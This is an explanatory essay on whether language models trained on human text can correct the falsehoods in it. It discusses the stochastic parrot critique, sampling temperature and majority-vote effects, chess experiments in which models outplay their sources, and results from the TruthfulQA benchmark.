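# Can a language model trained to imitate human text correct the falsehoods in it?

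## The claim that language models only repeat, and the argument built on it

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a passage of text. It can write by choosing a word, adding it to the passage and estimating again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models of this kind. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. That text contains many falsehoods, including rumours, slips of the pen, folk wisdom and the mistaken science of its day. Since 2021, a well-known criticism has been that such a program can only repeat the material in its training text. If that is right, it seems to follow that the program will repeat the errors too and can never correct them.

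### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Pretraining repeats these steps across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

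The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose a question appears a hundred times in the training text, followed by answer A seventy times and answer B thirty times, and nothing in the contexts helps predict which answer follows. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, whether or not A is true.

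To produce text, software has to use the probabilities to pick each token. It can always take the most likely token, draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or draw only from a shortlist of likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours more likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With *T* at 0.5, a split of 70 to 30 becomes roughly 84 to 16. With *T* close to zero, answer A comes out every time.

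A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. To make a usable chatbot, developers fine-tune the base model, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores often come from people who rank responses. In the essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges lists other sources of reward that developers now use, including whether code runs and passes its tests, and whether an automated theorem prover accepts a proof.

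### The stochastic parrot

The criticism got its name from Bender, Gebru and colleagues' 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random according to some probability distribution. Much of the paper concerns the harm that huge, poorly documented collections of web text can do, above all by passing on prejudice. Its famous definition, which comes late, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about which forms tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning".

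The definition rests on a theory that a language pairs forms (sounds, letters, signs) with meanings, and that speakers use this pairing to get a thought across to someone else. Training text supplies only the forms, without the thoughts that the writers wanted to share or the things they were writing about. Bender, Gebru and colleagues therefore concluded that a language model produces text with no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. In their view, readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for a mind behind words.

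The paper also expected models to reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input. Lowering the sampling temperature is one way this can happen, since a view that 70 per cent of the sources express can then appear in 84 per cent of the answers, or in all of them. The paper also warned of "value-lock", in which a model that nobody retrains keeps older views in circulation after society has moved on. It allowed that fine-tuning might help if people took care to find suitable data. Even in 2021, then, the paper left open the possibility of updating a model, but only through the work of people outside it.

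Bender, a linguist, has held to this position since. In an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, one of the editors asked whether a program that produces novel sentences can really be parroting. Bender answered that the word "stochastic" covers this, because the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". In a history of the idea of artificial intelligence, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn its users' remarks into questions. Bender wrote that the new models are more complex and draw on vast amounts of text instead of hand-written rules, but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Bender suggests that the program repeatedly outputs likely next words and people interpret the result as reasoning.

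In the interview, Bender attributed the many true outputs to chance. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, in The Student Life, reported a lecture in which Bender compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that displays stock answers. This goes too far, because the toy's answer has no connection with the question, whereas a base model's answer depends on what people wrote about the subject. Where most of them wrote the truth, the likeliest continuation will usually be true. Bender is right in the narrower sense that pretraining does not reward truth as such, so a base model's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its sources.

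Critics also dispute the theory of meaning. The 2021 paper took it from earlier work by Bender and Alexander Koller, who defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are always about something outside language. Gyges objects that this makes the conclusion true by definition. If meaning must involve something outside language, and the training data contain only language, no observation of a model could count against the claim. As Gyges also points out, Bender and Koller concede that a learner that sees computer code together with tests of that code gets partial access to what the code means.

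Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) gave a broader reply in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and they think it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they address the parrot charge along with several others, and they argue from behaviour, since people judge one another's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. In the comments there, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample. A large enough look-up table could give a fitting reply to every typed message, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who made it. The correction of falsehoods depends less on this dispute than one might expect, because a table that gives the right answer where most people err has provided the correction, whether or not it is intelligent. But Maudlin's remark about the makers is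 still relevant, because it matters where the right answer came from.

### Four things that "only repeats" can mean

On its crudest reading, the claim that language models only repeat means that they store sentences and play them back. No careful critic defends this reading. Bender explicitly rejects it, and so do the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), who are otherwise among the firmest sceptics. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data and that they can memorise only a limited amount.

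A second reading is that the model recombines phrases, as "stitching together" suggests. Recombining single words would not set it apart, since everyone who writes English does that. Older n-gram models recombined phrases almost literally. They predicted each word from the few words just before it, usually five or fewer, by counting what had followed those words in the training text. Current models respond to structure that such counts miss. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where the subject and verb were side by side. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them. Other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model then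 made more agreement errors, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

The claim may also mean that the model matches the statistics of a body of text. This is almost exactly what pretraining aims at, as the example of the 70 and the 30 passages shows. But most prompts that people type have never occurred before, so the training text contains no frequencies to look up, and the model has to extend the pattern to cases that nobody has written.

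Finally, a model can imitate different kinds of speaker. Training text has many authors, and the opening of a passage carries clues about who is writing. "What caused the fire at the warehouse?" leads to different continuations in an insurer's report and in a thread of neighbourhood gossip. A good predictor has to use these clues because they change what comes next. A base model therefore has no single opinion to repeat. The same model can continue either text, and the wording of a prompt can shift its output toward the better informed of the two.

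To some degree all of this is true of a base model, with copying the exception and statistical matching the nearest to literal truth. Training on rewards changes the picture, because a reward need not depend on how often people have written something. In one common version the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The best solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to

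old probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the original model gives a popular wrong answer with probability 98 per cent and the right answer with probability 2 per cent, a checker scores the right answer 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.2. The exponential factor for the right answer is then about 148, which raises that answer's probability from 2 per cent to about 75 per cent. On this question, the trained model no longer matches the statistics of its pretraining text. It may well still copy occasional passages and imitate some kind of speaker, because its vocabulary and manner still come largely from pretraining.

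The same formula shows two limits. A reward multiplies the probability that the model already gives an answer, so an answer it almost never produces will rarely be rewarded. And if the people giving the rewards believe the popular answer, training will lower the probability of the right answer from 2 per cent to almost zero.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the reasoning from repetition to uncorrectable error goes like this:

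1. Developers train the model only to reproduce human statements.
2. A reproducer can say only what its sources said.
3. Correcting a falsehood requires a standard independent of those sources.
4. So the model cannot correct the falsehoods that it absorbed.

Felin and Holweg come close to defending the whole argument. They imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything published up to then. They argue that, if asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would restate the consensus and call the view delusional. The works of Aristotle and Ptolemy, and the many textbooks that summarised them, would make up far more of its training text than the few pages supporting Galileo. They argue that the model also couldn't tell sound heresies from unsound beliefs. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, for example, also published claims about astrology,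 which were popular with educated readers. Felin and Holweg see nothing in the word statistics that would separate the two kinds of belief.

Much supports the claim that language models are trained only to reproduce human text. The pretraining loss measures only how well the model's predictions match what people wrote. People then write or choose many of the fine-tuning examples and rank the model's responses. Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, describes this ranking as a person outside the model cultivating a set of responses within it by recommending some answers. On that description, human judgement goes into every stage of training.

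Millière and Buckner reply that concluding "all it does is predict tokens" from the training objective is a mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. Later training aims at something other than prediction, and the goal that shaped a system is not a full account of what the finished system does. Someone who learns history only to pass an exam may still end up knowing history. Gyges adds that the 2021 paper defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, so the definition excludes a model whose developers also trained it on test results.

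Gyges has the stronger argument where a machine can check the answer, as with code and formal proof. But no such checker exists for much of what people ask, such as whether a general was present at a battle or whether a herb helps anyone sleep. For these questions, the reward comes from human raters or from another model that learned from them, and the premise needs only a small change to say that developers train the model to produce what people wrote or what people approve of.

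The idea that a machine can say only what its sources said is far older than neural networks. Bender quotes an 1843 letter in which Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". In a modern version of the idea, Felin and Holweg call a language model "translation generalized", meaning that it turns one way of saying something into another way of saying the same thing. In support they cite findings that slightly rewording a well-known puzzle, such as the Monty Hall problem, made models fail badly, as if they had learned the wording of the answer instead of the reasoning. Millière and Buckner state the doubt more carefully, saying that models may do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail on cases that do not.

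Yet a program that can put "not" into a sentence can contradict every statement in its sources, so producing new content is easy. It can also combine statements to reach a conclusion that neither author stated. For example, if one text gives a woman's year of birth as 1820 and another has her dying in 1875 at the age of 62, at least one of the two is wrong. AI systems have since produced new results in research mathematics, which they could hardly have done by paraphrase alone. Felin and Holweg limited their claims to past and present AI and allowed that future systems might do more. The premise is false as a limit on what a model can output. But the correction is only one of very many possible outputs, and something has to make it more likely than the error.

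Felin and Holweg argue that a body of text cannot be checked by consulting the same text again. A scientist can run an experiment, but a model trained on the books of 1633 has only those books. Salvaggio distinguishes the picture of the world that arises from a body of writing from the actual state of the world, and does not think that a live data feed closes the gap. If a chatbot consults a railway's data to see whether a train has left, the data reach it as more text, which in Salvaggio's view changes little about meaning. But the data matter a great deal for correctness, because the train either has left or has not, and the data can override what the model would otherwise have said.

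The court comparison also has a weakness, because it treats the training text as one witness when the text holds the words of millions of people who disagree. It includes measurements, account books, calculations and reports of experiments. Testing a statement requires a standard independent of that statement, not of everything anyone has written. In the 1633 case, Copernicus's book had been in print for ninety years, and Galileo had published his telescope observations of Jupiter's moons in 1610. Much of the evidence against the old astronomy was therefore already in print, though far more text supported the old view. The premise alone doesn't settle whether a model would give that evidence more weight than its share of the pages, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

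### What counts as a correction, and of which errors

The conclusion that a model "cannot correct what it absorbed" does not distinguish between detecting a falsehood, stating the correction, and getting rid of the false belief. For example, a model detects the popular falsehood that bats are blind if its behaviour or internal activity distinguishes that claim from true statements about bats. It states the correction if it says, when asked, that bats can see. The belief is gone only when it no longer affects the model's other answers, including answers to questions that don't mention it.

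A model can reject a falsehood when asked about it directly and still repeat it or rely on it elsewhere. It might mark "bats are blind" as false in a true-or-false quiz and still write a blind bat into a story, because the story makes that the likelier continuation. Another model might answer the direct question correctly and then, when a user asks for help with lighting near a bat roost, advise that the lamps do not matter because the animals cannot see them. That model has stated the correction but kept the false belief, which a test of direct answers alone would miss.

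The word "absorbed" also covers different cases. Some falsehoods are corpus-wide, meaning that nothing in the training text contradicts them outright. Suppose a plaque on a village church gives the wrong date of construction, and every guidebook copies it. Choosing between guidebooks won't produce the right year. But the accounts of the quarry that supplied the stone may show that the quarry opened a century after the date on the plaque. A reader who put the two together could catch the mistake, even though no sentence corrects it.

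Other errors are made by many people and contradicted by others. For example, there is a familiar saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, which any meteorologist will deny. The benchmark TruthfulQA consists of questions likely to draw errors of this sort from a model. The argument from repetition fails here even if a model can only repeat, because it could correct the error by repeating the meteorologists. The difficulty is getting it to repeat them when they are in the minority. The thought experiment about Galileo also concerns a minority view losing to a majority. The old astronomy was dominant in 1633, but Copernicus had already contradicted it in print, so the truth was not missing from the text.

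Scattered errors differ from speaker to speaker, so no single wrong answer dominates. Suppose twenty people copy a telephone number from a poster and five of them make a mistake, each at a different digit. Fifteen copies agree, and each wrong version occurs once. A program that gives the most likely version will always give the right number, although a quarter of its sources got it wrong. It doesn't need an outside standard or any understanding of telephones. Researchers have tested whether the same effect lets a model play chess better than the mediocre players whose games it learned from.

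## What a model gains by imitating many speakers at once

A model trained on all twenty copies of the telephone number can give the right one, depending on how the software chooses an answer from the model's probabilities. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether a program that imitates people could outdo them, and found little written on the subject. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, stated the question mathematically and tested it on chess.

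### Sampling from the average never beats the best source

Imagine a group of sources who answer questions. For each question, one source picked at random supplies the answer that goes into the training data. A reward function scores every possible answer, for instance 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues give, a model "transcends" its sources if its average reward on a set of test questions is higher than that of the best single source:

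R(model) > max R(source *i*), taken over all sources *i*.

To transcend its sources, a model must do better than the best contributor, not just the typical one. Even then, it can still be wrong most of the time if the best contributor was poor.

Suppose training works perfectly and data is unlimited. The model with the lowest loss then assigns each answer the average of the sources' probabilities for it. Sampling from that average at temperature 1 is equivalent to choosing a source at random and letting that source answer. The model's reward is therefore the mean of the sources' rewards, which cannot exceed the best source's reward. If three sources are right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 60 per cent of the time. A bigger network would not help, because the imitation is already perfect.

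The argument from repetition holds to this extent, but the proof assumes that every source is equally likely to address every question, which is not how people write.

### Temperature turns imitation into a vote

Lowering the temperature widens the lead of the more common answer. Suppose 40 per cent of speakers give the true answer to a question, and the other 60 per cent split evenly between six false answers, so that each false answer has a share of 10 per cent. At temperature 0.5 the software squares the shares, which gives 0.16 for the truth and 0.01 for each error, and divides by the total of 0.22. This raises the probability of the true answer to about 73 per cent. If the wrong speakers all give the same false answer, the squares are 0.16 and 0.36, and the probability of the true answer falls to about 31 per cent, even though 40 per cent of speakers still give it.

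| What the wrong 60 per cent say | Truth at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six false answers, 10 per cent each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One false answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| One false answer at 45 per cent, fifteen others at 1 per cent each | 40% | 44% | 0% |

The last row shows that a moderate temperature can help a little even where a temperature close to zero makes the model wrong every time. This is because squaring the probabilities lowers the combined share of the fifteen rare errors by more than it raises the share of the popular one.

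Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling at a temperature close to zero amounts to a vote among the sources, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority. They prove that the model outperforms its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if this vote does.

A model that always gives the most likely answer can be more accurate than its source, even if it imitates only one. Suppose an expert knows every answer but sometimes picks one at random. The right answer is still the most likely one on every question, so the model leaves out the expert's mistakes. A model trained on a weaker model's labels can improve on them in the same way.

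Sources who are mostly ignorant can also produce a good vote. Suppose five specialists each know a different fifth of the questions and guess among ten options on the rest. Each is right 28 per cent of the time, 20 per cent from knowledge and 8 per cent from luck. On any one question, one specialist knows the answer and the other four guess, so the correct answer wins the vote with an average share of 28 per cent, against 8 per cent for each wrong option.

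The general condition for this comes from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. Suppose jurors choose between two verdicts, their errors are independent, and each juror has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the jury grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty.

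List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any number of options. Large groups still tend to choose the true option if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular false one, even if each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the true option and 35 and 25 per cent chances of choosing two false ones, the true option wins outright 41 per cent of the time among 11 voters, about 60 per cent among 51, and about 96 per cent among 1001. A vote inside a language model should therefore be more reliable on a subject that thousands of independent writers have covered than on one that eleven web pages mention. But if voters are more likely to choose a particular falsehood than any other option, a larger crowd chooses that falsehood more reliably.

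### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Chess is a good test of these ideas because ratings measure skill well and a strong program can score every move. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on games drawn from about a billion that people had played on lichess.org in 2023. Each model trained only on games by players rated no higher than a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in games written in ordinary chess notation. They received no rules, view of the board or player ratings.

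To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. At temperature 1 they lost that advantage, as the proof about averages predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not play above its cap.

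The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. Stockfish's estimates show that lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's average chance of winning only from about 38 to 40 per cent, but in some positions the gain was more than twice as large. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move about 30 per cent of the time instead of 23. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing sensibly until they blunder at an important moment. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* describes such a blunder as a choice most of the player's peers would have recognised as wrong.

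Zhang and colleagues think differences in diversity explain why the third model failed. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the most variety in the games capped at 1000 and the least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random mistakes. The measurements are consistent with this, but they come from only three sets of games and leave out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

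Another possible explanation is that a network this small, playing without a view of the board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. An older project, described by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, gives this some support. Its nine networks predict the moves of players at nine levels, from 1100 to 1900, and each plays above the level of the players it imitates. Anderson and colleagues compare playing against the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. So averaging can still help above 1500, at least for networks of a different design, each measured against a narrow band of players.

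The Maia networks also show that chess players' mistakes are not entirely random. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a vote among weaker players would repeat the mistake.

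The players also vote only in a loose sense. After about the fifteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so there is usually just one recorded move to count. The model has to rely on what players did in other positions that it treats as similar. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal activity, positions where one side had already won lay apart from opening positions, which suggests that the network groups positions in a meaningful way. They write that low temperature removed errors, but that this gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of any human expert.

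### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising and describes two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. In skill selection, the model draws its answer on each topic mainly from the people who know that topic. In skill generalization, the model combines facts that no single source had together.

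To study each in isolation, the researchers built a fictional world by taking the structure of a real collection of facts and replacing the names with made-up ones. This world had about 25,000 people, places and other things, and 54,500 facts about them that no pretrained model could have seen. Each simulated expert had a partial or partly false version of the world and wrote paragraphs about it, with sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". The researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models on these paragraphs and then asked them to complete sentences of the same kind.

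In the denoising experiment, every expert had correct beliefs about a random part of the world and random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model reached more than 80 per cent accuracy when it always chose the most likely word. A correct answer given by about 20 per cent of the experts can still be the most common one, because the false answers are spread over many different names. When the model sampled at temperature 1 instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

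Skill selection doesn't need a lower temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 60 per cent. If both wrote equally about both fields, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would also score 60. But if each writes nine tenths of the text in their own field, the imitator is right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent of the time in both fields. The proof that an imitator cannot beat its best source doesn't apply here, because the sources don't write equally often on every question.

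Abreu and colleagues derive the condition for two sources, which is that a source must tend to supply a larger share of the text on questions where it is more accurate. In their simulation, the experts knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

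Selection matters for popular misconceptions because a simple majority vote would favor the misconception. If meteorologists write most of the text about lightning, a model can learn the truth from them even though most people believe the saying. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and they offer selection as the remedy. But the false beliefs in their simulation again seem to have been random substitutions, so it did not test what happens when many non-experts write the same false sentence. Outside a simulation, experts may not write most of the text on a topic, because people who hold a mistaken belief may write about it far more than those who know better.

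The researchers tested skill generalization with facts that take two steps to work out. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer received, but neither could say which award the film's writer had won. The training text contained the single facts and 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. The model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required combining facts from different experts, compared with 20 per cent for a method that guesses from word associations. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised this to 37 per cent. When the researchers let the model name the intermediate person before answering, it got more than 60 per cent right.

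The model knew almost all the individual facts, so its difficulty was in combining them without writing down the intermediate step. Naming the writer first turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. A model would need to combine facts in this way to catch the wrong date on the church plaque from the quarry's accounts. But the experts in this experiment made no errors, so the model never had to weigh its own conclusion against a false sentence in the training text.

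### From chess moves to factual claims

Temperature acts on one token at a time, and while a chess move takes only a few characters, a factual claim can run to many words. Suppose 40 per cent of sources correctly date an event to 1899, and the rest split evenly between the six years from 1901 to 1906. The true year is then four times as common as any other. But if the model writes the year in two pieces, it first has to choose between "18" and "19", and 60 per cent of the sources give a year starting with "19". At temperature 0.5, this choice lowers the probability of the true year from 40 to 31 per cent, the same as if all the wrong sources had agreed on one year. Close to temperature zero, the model almost always starts with "19" and so gets the year wrong.

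Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is different from favouring answers that are likely as a whole. They propose a procedure that comes closer to favouring likely whole answers. It repeatedly picks a place in a draft answer, writes a new ending from there, and tends to keep the new version if the whole has become more probable. On a set of mathematics problems, base models using this procedure performed nearly as well as models trained with rewards, without any further training. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that, with realistic amounts of computation, such procedures do not accurately produce the distribution they aim for. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) proposes training the model to prefer likely whole answers.

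People can also state the same fact in many ways, which splits its votes among different wordings, a problem with no real counterpart in chess. When Zhang and colleagues extended their work to questions about Wikipedia passages, they used a second language model to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Lower temperatures improved the scores there too. But the model answering the questions was given the relevant passage, so the result is little evidence that lower temperatures correct falsehoods learned in training.

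When nobody has written about a claim, the model has to extend a pattern, as the chess model does in a new position. That pattern may be what is true or only what sounds true. To separate the two, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and of obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility.

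Independence is the hardest condition to meet outside chess. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbook. Common causes like this correlate people's judgments even when nobody influences anyone else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Copying makes the problem worse, because fifty websites that repeat one mistaken page add fifty passages to the training text but no new evidence.

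A more realistic version of the jury theorem allows for shared evidence that sometimes misleads everyone. In that version, the reliability of a growing crowd approaches a limit below certainty. The limit is the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the shared evidence misleads people on a tenth of all questions, even an unlimited number of voters will get those questions wrong.

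Scattered errors can also make a model look better at recognising truth than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) considers a problem for which half the training answers are correct and the other half are divided among several errors. A model that only matches frequencies will rate the correct answer above each error, so an experiment that compares answers in pairs will seem to show a preference for truth. When the errors in Krestnikov's experiments followed one consistent false rule, the correct answers' advantage mostly disappeared.

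Votes among separate language models give a rough idea of how much their errors overlap in practice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models was the best practical way to pick from twelve candidate solutions on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. Voting helped because the models made different errors, but it could not remove the errors they shared.

On other tasks, models share many of their errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. In the tests of legal facts in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong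 option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

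## Errors that many speakers share

Averaging over many speakers does little to correct a popular misconception. People who believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis all give the same wrong answer, so their errors do not cancel out.

### Imitative falsehoods and invented details

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood in the model's training text. They contrast it with errors that come from poor learning. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643. Hardly anyone can have written that wrong number, so GPT-3 did not get it by imitation. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a model that predicted its training text better would make fewer such mistakes.

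An invented detail is more like the multiplication error than like a myth. Suppose the training text mentions a village schoolteacher once, without a date of birth. A base model asked for the date will probably produce one, because a date usually follows questions of that form. But no particular date is much more likely than the others, so a second sample will probably give a different one. In contrast, a model asked about cracking knuckles can answer every time that it causes arthritis. Repeated sampling can therefore expose an invented date of birth, but it makes a myth look well supported.

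Larger models predict text better, so Lin and colleagues expected them to make fewer mistakes of ignorance but more imitative falsehoods. They called the increase in imitative falsehoods inverse scaling, because most abilities improve as models grow.

### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

To test this, the three researchers wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Each was meant to draw a false answer that some people would give. The questions include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. The researchers tried some of their questions on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They used this experience to write another 380 without trying them out.

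An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Because a model could get full marks for truthfulness by never answering, the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. The human score was 94 per cent, but it came from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each.

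Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the participant's. Another 37 per cent of the model's answers were truthful but uninformative, which is better than repeating a falsehood but doesn't correct it.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17 per cent less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Smaller models may score better partly because they give true but uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Uninformative answers do not fully explain the pattern, however, because larger models also did worse when choosing among ready-made answers, a task on which no model clearly beat guessing.

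Another possible explanation was that, by keeping questions GPT-3 got wrong, the researchers may have collected confusingly worded questions instead of questions about real misconceptions. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same decline with size, although the researchers had not selected questions that those models got wrong. This is good evidence that many of the false answers were imitative, although Lin and colleagues accept that it does not rule out subtler weaknesses to do with meaning.

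"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" concludes that making GPT-3 five times larger is unlikely to improve its score on the paper's truthfulness benchmark dramatically. The paper suggests that fine-tuning is more promising, if the model is trained to do something other than imitate text from the web.

### Misconceptions in later models

Part of that forecast was correct. In January 2025, Lin, Chua and Evans reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. Chat models also scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that fine-tuning helped substantially.

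But inverse scaling had disappeared, and even among recent base models, the larger ones seemed to do better. Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether this would hold in a rigorous test of free-form answers. If it does, better prediction of human text no longer makes a model more likely to repeat these particular myths, as the 2021 results suggested it did.

One possible reason is that the later models' training text included the test. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting flaws in multiple-choice tests, found 47 per cent of its sample of TruthfulQA questions online. A model trained on a question together with its right answer can answer correctly by imitation. Another possible reason is that larger models are better at recognising the kind of text in which a careful answer follows. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

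The multiple-choice format also had a flaw. It offered one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker who knew nothing could often succeed by picking the odd one out. The 2025 version offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, so they probably had not relied on this trick.

The new version has a weakness of its own, because the wording of an answer often shows whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very simple classifier sorted 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly into true and false without the question, using only six features of their wording, such as length and the number of negations. Its success came mostly from negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers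 and no false ones. The paper also cites an experiment in which a small language model, fine-tuned to choose between the answers without the question, reached 83 per cent.

This is a natural result of asking about myths, since the true answer is usually a denial. But a model that habitually denies whatever a question suggests can then appear knowledgeable. To test the effect of this habit, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs, mostly about myths, in which the true answer was a plain positive statement and the false one contained negations and a hedge. They then trained classifiers to recognise true answers from various language models' internal representations of text. The classifier built on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored only 26.7 per cent on the new pairs after training on the full benchmark, far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. It scored 45 per cent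 after training on 476 pairs chosen to remove the cues. Eight of the nine classifiers did better with the cleaned set.

Free-form answers avoid some of these problems. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended the benchmark beyond English, found that scores from a language model judge matched human ratings more closely than multiple-choice scores did. It also found that models did better across languages on questions about universal knowledge than on questions whose answers depend on context or date.

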